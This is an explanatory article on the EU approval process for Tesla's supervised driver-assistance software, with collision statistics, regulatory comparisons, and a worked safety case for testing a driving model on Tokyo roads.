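Tesla had announced that the EU vote could take place on 6 October 2026. The agenda for that day listed only 25 minutes of discussion, and the committee of national vehicle experts did not vote. *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval* (Prior, 2026) reports that regulators then postponed a vote from 1 December to 15 December. The new agenda contains the words "with possible vote", so the committee could still put off the decision. As of 4 December, it had not voted.

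Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Tesla Mag calculates that the 12 countries have 28.6% of the population, and that adding Germany and France would bring the total to 14 countries and 62.4%. Adding any one of Spain, Poland or Romania would then meet both thresholds, while any other single country would leave the total just short of 65%. A government that recognised the Dutch approval can still vote against extending it.

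The objections were mostly about speed and driver attention. Clubic's *Tesla repousse encore l’arrivée de son FSD dans l’Union européenne* reports that France's transport minister, Philippe Tabarot, refused the system in July because it could drive at 70 km/h in a 50 km/h zone if other traffic did. Sweden asked the EU to reject it unless Tesla removed the option to exceed the speed limit. Germany also objected to the name "Full Self-Driving".

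In response, Tesla capped the speed offset, tightened its monitoring of drivers and renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving. Germany's transport minister backed fast EU approval (Stan, 2026, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software*). France commissioned UTAC, a French vehicle-testing company, to test two cars instead of relying on Tesla's data. On 4 December, Tabarot announced that France would vote in favour (Claims Journal, 2026, *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level*). His ministry also asked Tesla to monitor the system more closely on French roads.

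A rejection would also affect countries that did not oppose the system. TechCentral.ie's *Tesla’s Christmas wish* cites the Danish road authority as explaining that the Dutch approval would lapse after six months, and that the national approvals based on it would lapse too.

### What RDW published

RDW has described its review but not released the results. According to RDW, its staff tested the system for more than 3,000 hours on tracks and public roads, including in busy cities and extreme weather. They compared data from test cars using the system in Europe with data from recent Teslas without it, and RDW's data experts checked Tesla's statistics. Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla also submitted documents on more than 400 requirements and results from over 4,500 track scenarios.

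This is a substantial programme, but outsiders cannot tell which signs, markings or countries it covered, or how often the system failed. RDW points out that manufacturers share commercially sensitive information with it. ARY News' *Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show* quotes RDW's general manager as saying, "Trust us on this, we tested it extensively." In April, RDW described the system as safer than other driver-assistance systems. In June, it called the system "at least as safe", in a statement that does not explain the change.

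The independence of the review became a political issue in the Netherlands. After Reuters reported that Tesla had given European regulators misleading safety data, the transport minister denied that RDW had based its approval on Tesla's statistics (Sterling, *Dutch transportation minister defends Tesla FSD approval*). He refused to pause the approval but said he would consider sharing RDW's research with parliament (DutchNews, *Minister won't review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns*). Reuters later obtained emails in which Tesla pressed RDW to scale back its review and objected to a bill of €365,000 (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show*). Such pressure makes a published test report more valuable, though it doesn't prove that the review was weak.

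Tesla's own submission has a more specific problem. RDW insists that the American and European versions of the software are not comparable, yet most of Tesla's collision evidence comes from customers in North America. Tesla compared their collision rate with that of manually driven Teslas in Europe that have active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking:

| Road type | FSD in North America, major collisions per million miles | Manual driving in Europe | Statistically clear difference? |
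|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 0.118 | 0.117 | No |
| Main road | 0.144 | 0.252 | Yes |
| Busy urban street | 0.383 | 0.454 | Yes, narrowly |
| Local street | 0.597 | 0.619 | No |

Tesla presents this as a success because European roads are already safer. That is fair, but the comparison can't show how the system handles European signs. Tesla acknowledges that it did not control for traffic, weather or time of day, and that its study of driver attention during lane changes used the North American monitoring system.

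The European test data include too few miles on local streets, where residential zones and cycle streets are most common, to establish how safe the system is there. Tesla's test cars had no collisions on these streets, but they covered only about 60,000 miles. Tesla drivers driving manually would average 0.15 collisions over that distance, counting both major and minor ones. The upper 95% bound on the system's collision rate is therefore about 20 times the manual rate.

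Evidence from customers is accumulating faster. In June, RDW reported that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million km in the Netherlands with the system "without any relevant incidents", but it does not define "relevant". At Tesla's average rate for manual driving in Europe, about four major collisions would be expected over that distance. If RDW means that there were no major collisions, whatever the cause, the result is encouraging, since at that rate it would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. If RDW counts only collisions that the system caused, the result is much weaker evidence of safety.

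### Local evidence outside the EU

The Dutch exemption has no force outside the EU. For cars that drive themselves, the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a vehicle to travel "safely and legally" in the places and circumstances its authorisation covers. A manufacturer therefore needs evidence that the vehicle obeys British traffic law as well as evidence that it avoids collisions. The government plans to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027. Driver-assistance systems still go through ordinary vehicle approval.

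Japan would in principle accept an approval of the example system under Regulation 171 from another member of the 1958 agreement. But an assessor could not learn from the certificate alone how often the model misreads a yellow line in Tokyo. Japan requires much more local detail for driverless services. Since April 2023, an operator has needed permission from the prefecture's public safety commission for a plan that specifies where the vehicles will run.

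China runs its own approval system. In February 2025, its industry ministry and market regulator told manufacturers to test driver assistance thoroughly and to report software updates. A draft mandatory standard followed in September 2025 and included tests on tracks and public roads. Tesla began rolling out its renamed software to some Chinese cars on 4 December 2026, according to Claims Journal, while Elon Musk still expected regulatory approval later that month.

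The US requires no advance approval of this kind. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate afterwards. It has two open investigations into Tesla's system, one into traffic violations such as running red lights and the other into failures to warn drivers when camera visibility is poor. Some states, including California, require permits for driverless cars.

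The UN rules for automated driving are still developing. Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, already requires a system to follow the traffic rules of the country it is driving in. The UN's vehicle-regulation forum set a target of June 2026 for adopting a broader regulation, built around a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer, physical tests and monitoring in service. Countries that joined only the parallel 1998 agreement, such as the US and China, would have to put its requirements into national law before they applied there. The example company should check which version of the rules applies in each market, and from what date, before it plans its tests.

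### A safety argument for Tokyo

The example company's main claim could be that, on the streets and in the weather its ODD covers, the car does not create an unreasonable risk by misreading Japanese roads while an attentive driver supervises. Several smaller claims support this one. Before running the tests, the company should record what would defeat each smaller claim, so that it can't explain away a bad result later.

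| Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company knows which local differences matter | List of differences between US and Japanese roads, zero-shot results and a search for weak slices | Nobody may have thought of a rare marking | A serious fault in a condition missing from the list |
| Pre-training left no unacceptable blind spot | Training records and a comparison with the base and control models | The records may be incomplete, and the control may share the fault | A repeated error that the base model also makes and the control does not |
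| The model reads critical signs and markings well enough | At most 12 errors in each slice of the Tokyo test | The test streets may be easier than the rest of the ODD | A 13th error in any slice |
| Fine-tuning removed no necessary ability | Case-by-case regression test | Some abilities are not in the test set | Loss of debris or wet lines beyond the limit set in advance |
| The planner applies Japanese rules | Replays with correct perception outputs, and closed-course drives | Two rules may conflict in an untested scene | A lane change across a solid yellow line that the model had read correctly |
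| The driver can correct the remaining errors | Trials with ordinary drivers over several months | Attention may fall further with longer use | Drivers who miss hazards or take over too late |
| The evidence describes the car on sale | Checksums for the weights, and records of the camera, map and software versions | A supplier may change a part without notice | A version in a customer's car that does not match the tested one |

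The row on drivers is probably the hardest to support. A Tokyo driver would notice the car heading for a pedestrian, but may not notice that it has misread a lane line while it is driving normally. The company should therefore not use driver supervision to excuse a failed slice test unless its trials show that drivers catch that error in time.

If a supplier pre-trained the backbone, the contract needs to require the supplier to provide the evidence for the second row. The company should ask for the training record and original weights that the assessor needs, a list of known failures, and notice of any change. The company also needs permission for an outside assessor to run the original model. A supplier that won't disclose its footage might still agree to count how often particular markings appear in it. If the supplier refuses that too, the company should not claim to know what the pre-training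 omitted.

### Retraining, release and reporting

A change to the model can invalidate evidence that was sound for the previous version. The company should decide in advance which tests each change triggers:

| Change | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|
| New backbone or different pre-training data | The whole argument, including the control model |
| More fine-tuning on Tokyo images | Every slice limit and the regression test, with new streets for any repaired slice |
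| New camera, lens or mounting height | Field of view, delay, distance estimates and the slices that depend on fine detail |
| New map or planner | Rule replays and closed-course drives |
| Extension of the ODD to expressways or snow | The list of differences, the training data and tests for the new conditions |
| New sign or marking on Japanese roads | Labels, perception tests and the planner's rule for that sign or marking |

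According to TechCentral.ie, European authorities already test each update before release and can refuse it, whereas nobody in the US approves driver-assistance software in advance. RDW assessed Tesla's later changes as well as its new name.

A staged release limits the harm from a fault that the tests missed. The company might begin with 20 cars and trained drivers, continue with a few hundred customers, and then open the system to everyone in the ODD. Each stage needs a condition for moving on. If the company wants 95% confidence that the car makes fewer than one dangerous lane error per 10,000 km, it needs about 30,000 independent kilometres without one, which 20 cars driving 100 km a day would cover in 15 days. The company should spread their routes across the whole ODD to keep the kilometres as independent as possible.

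Driver interventions are a poor measure by themselves, because drivers can only correct what they notice. The company should also save a random sample of scenes, within privacy law, and have people check the model's output. The company can also look for places where the model's description conflicts with the map, or where many cars make the same unusual manoeuvre. If a fault could injure someone, the company should report it immediately and, if necessary, restrict the system remotely. Its regular reports should state how many yellow lines and stop signs the cars encountered, since ten faults in 1,000 encounters and ten in a million require different responses.

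For now, RDW requires Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly, and it can investigate or impose measures. But the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), an independent road-safety group, argues that Europe lacks a body like NHTSA to examine these systems across borders. If an inherited fault made cars misread the same marking in Belgium, France and Spain, the three national authorities could each receive a handful of reports and fail to connect them.

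### The dispute over local testing

Developers argue that most of driving is the same everywhere, and that evidence from billions of kilometres is more informative than a short test in each country. Tesla also argues against judging its system only by its manoeuvres, because safety also depends on driver monitoring, education and the driver's ability to take over. Countries that have approved the system point out that the driver is responsible for obeying traffic law. On this view, if the system prevents crashes, delaying approval allows some crashes that it would have prevented.

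Safety groups reply that nobody has published evidence for that benefit. In its letter *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), ETSC asked RDW how it had verified that the system would be equally safe in all member states, given their different roads and traffic. In *Tesla “FSD (Supervised)”* (2026), a letter to transport ministers, ETSC urged them to wait for evidence from Dutch roads and for public answers from someone other than the manufacturer. The letter cites drivers in the Netherlands who had filmed the system crossing solid lines, and two fatal US crashes that federal investigators linked to overreliance on driver assistance.

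The developers are right that nobody can prove a low crash rate separately in every country before release. A company would need to drive about 17 million km without a major collision to show with 95% confidence that the system has fewer of them than manually driven Teslas in Europe. Tesla's European tests covered about a tenth of that distance in total. A small country could wait years for such proof. Dutch or German evidence about braking for pedestrians should mostly hold there too.

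General evidence is much weaker where the rules differ. The Belgian road test suggests that a system could detect every pedestrian in Brussels and still lack the rule against overtaking on a cycle street. Millions of kilometres of driving in countries without such streets would not reveal this fault. Making the driver responsible for any fine does not correct the system's error, and visiting drivers may not know the rule either.

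Testing what differs between countries also takes far less data than measuring a national crash rate. The Tokyo budget requires 400 yellow lines between lanes, while measuring a crash rate requires 17 million km of driving. Authorities could accept general evidence for abilities that transfer well, and require each manufacturer to list the signs, markings and rules specific to a country and publish its results on them. This would answer ETSC's question about equal safety without repeating the whole approval 27 times. It would not measure overreliance, which needs long trials with ordinary drivers, though not necessarily in every country.
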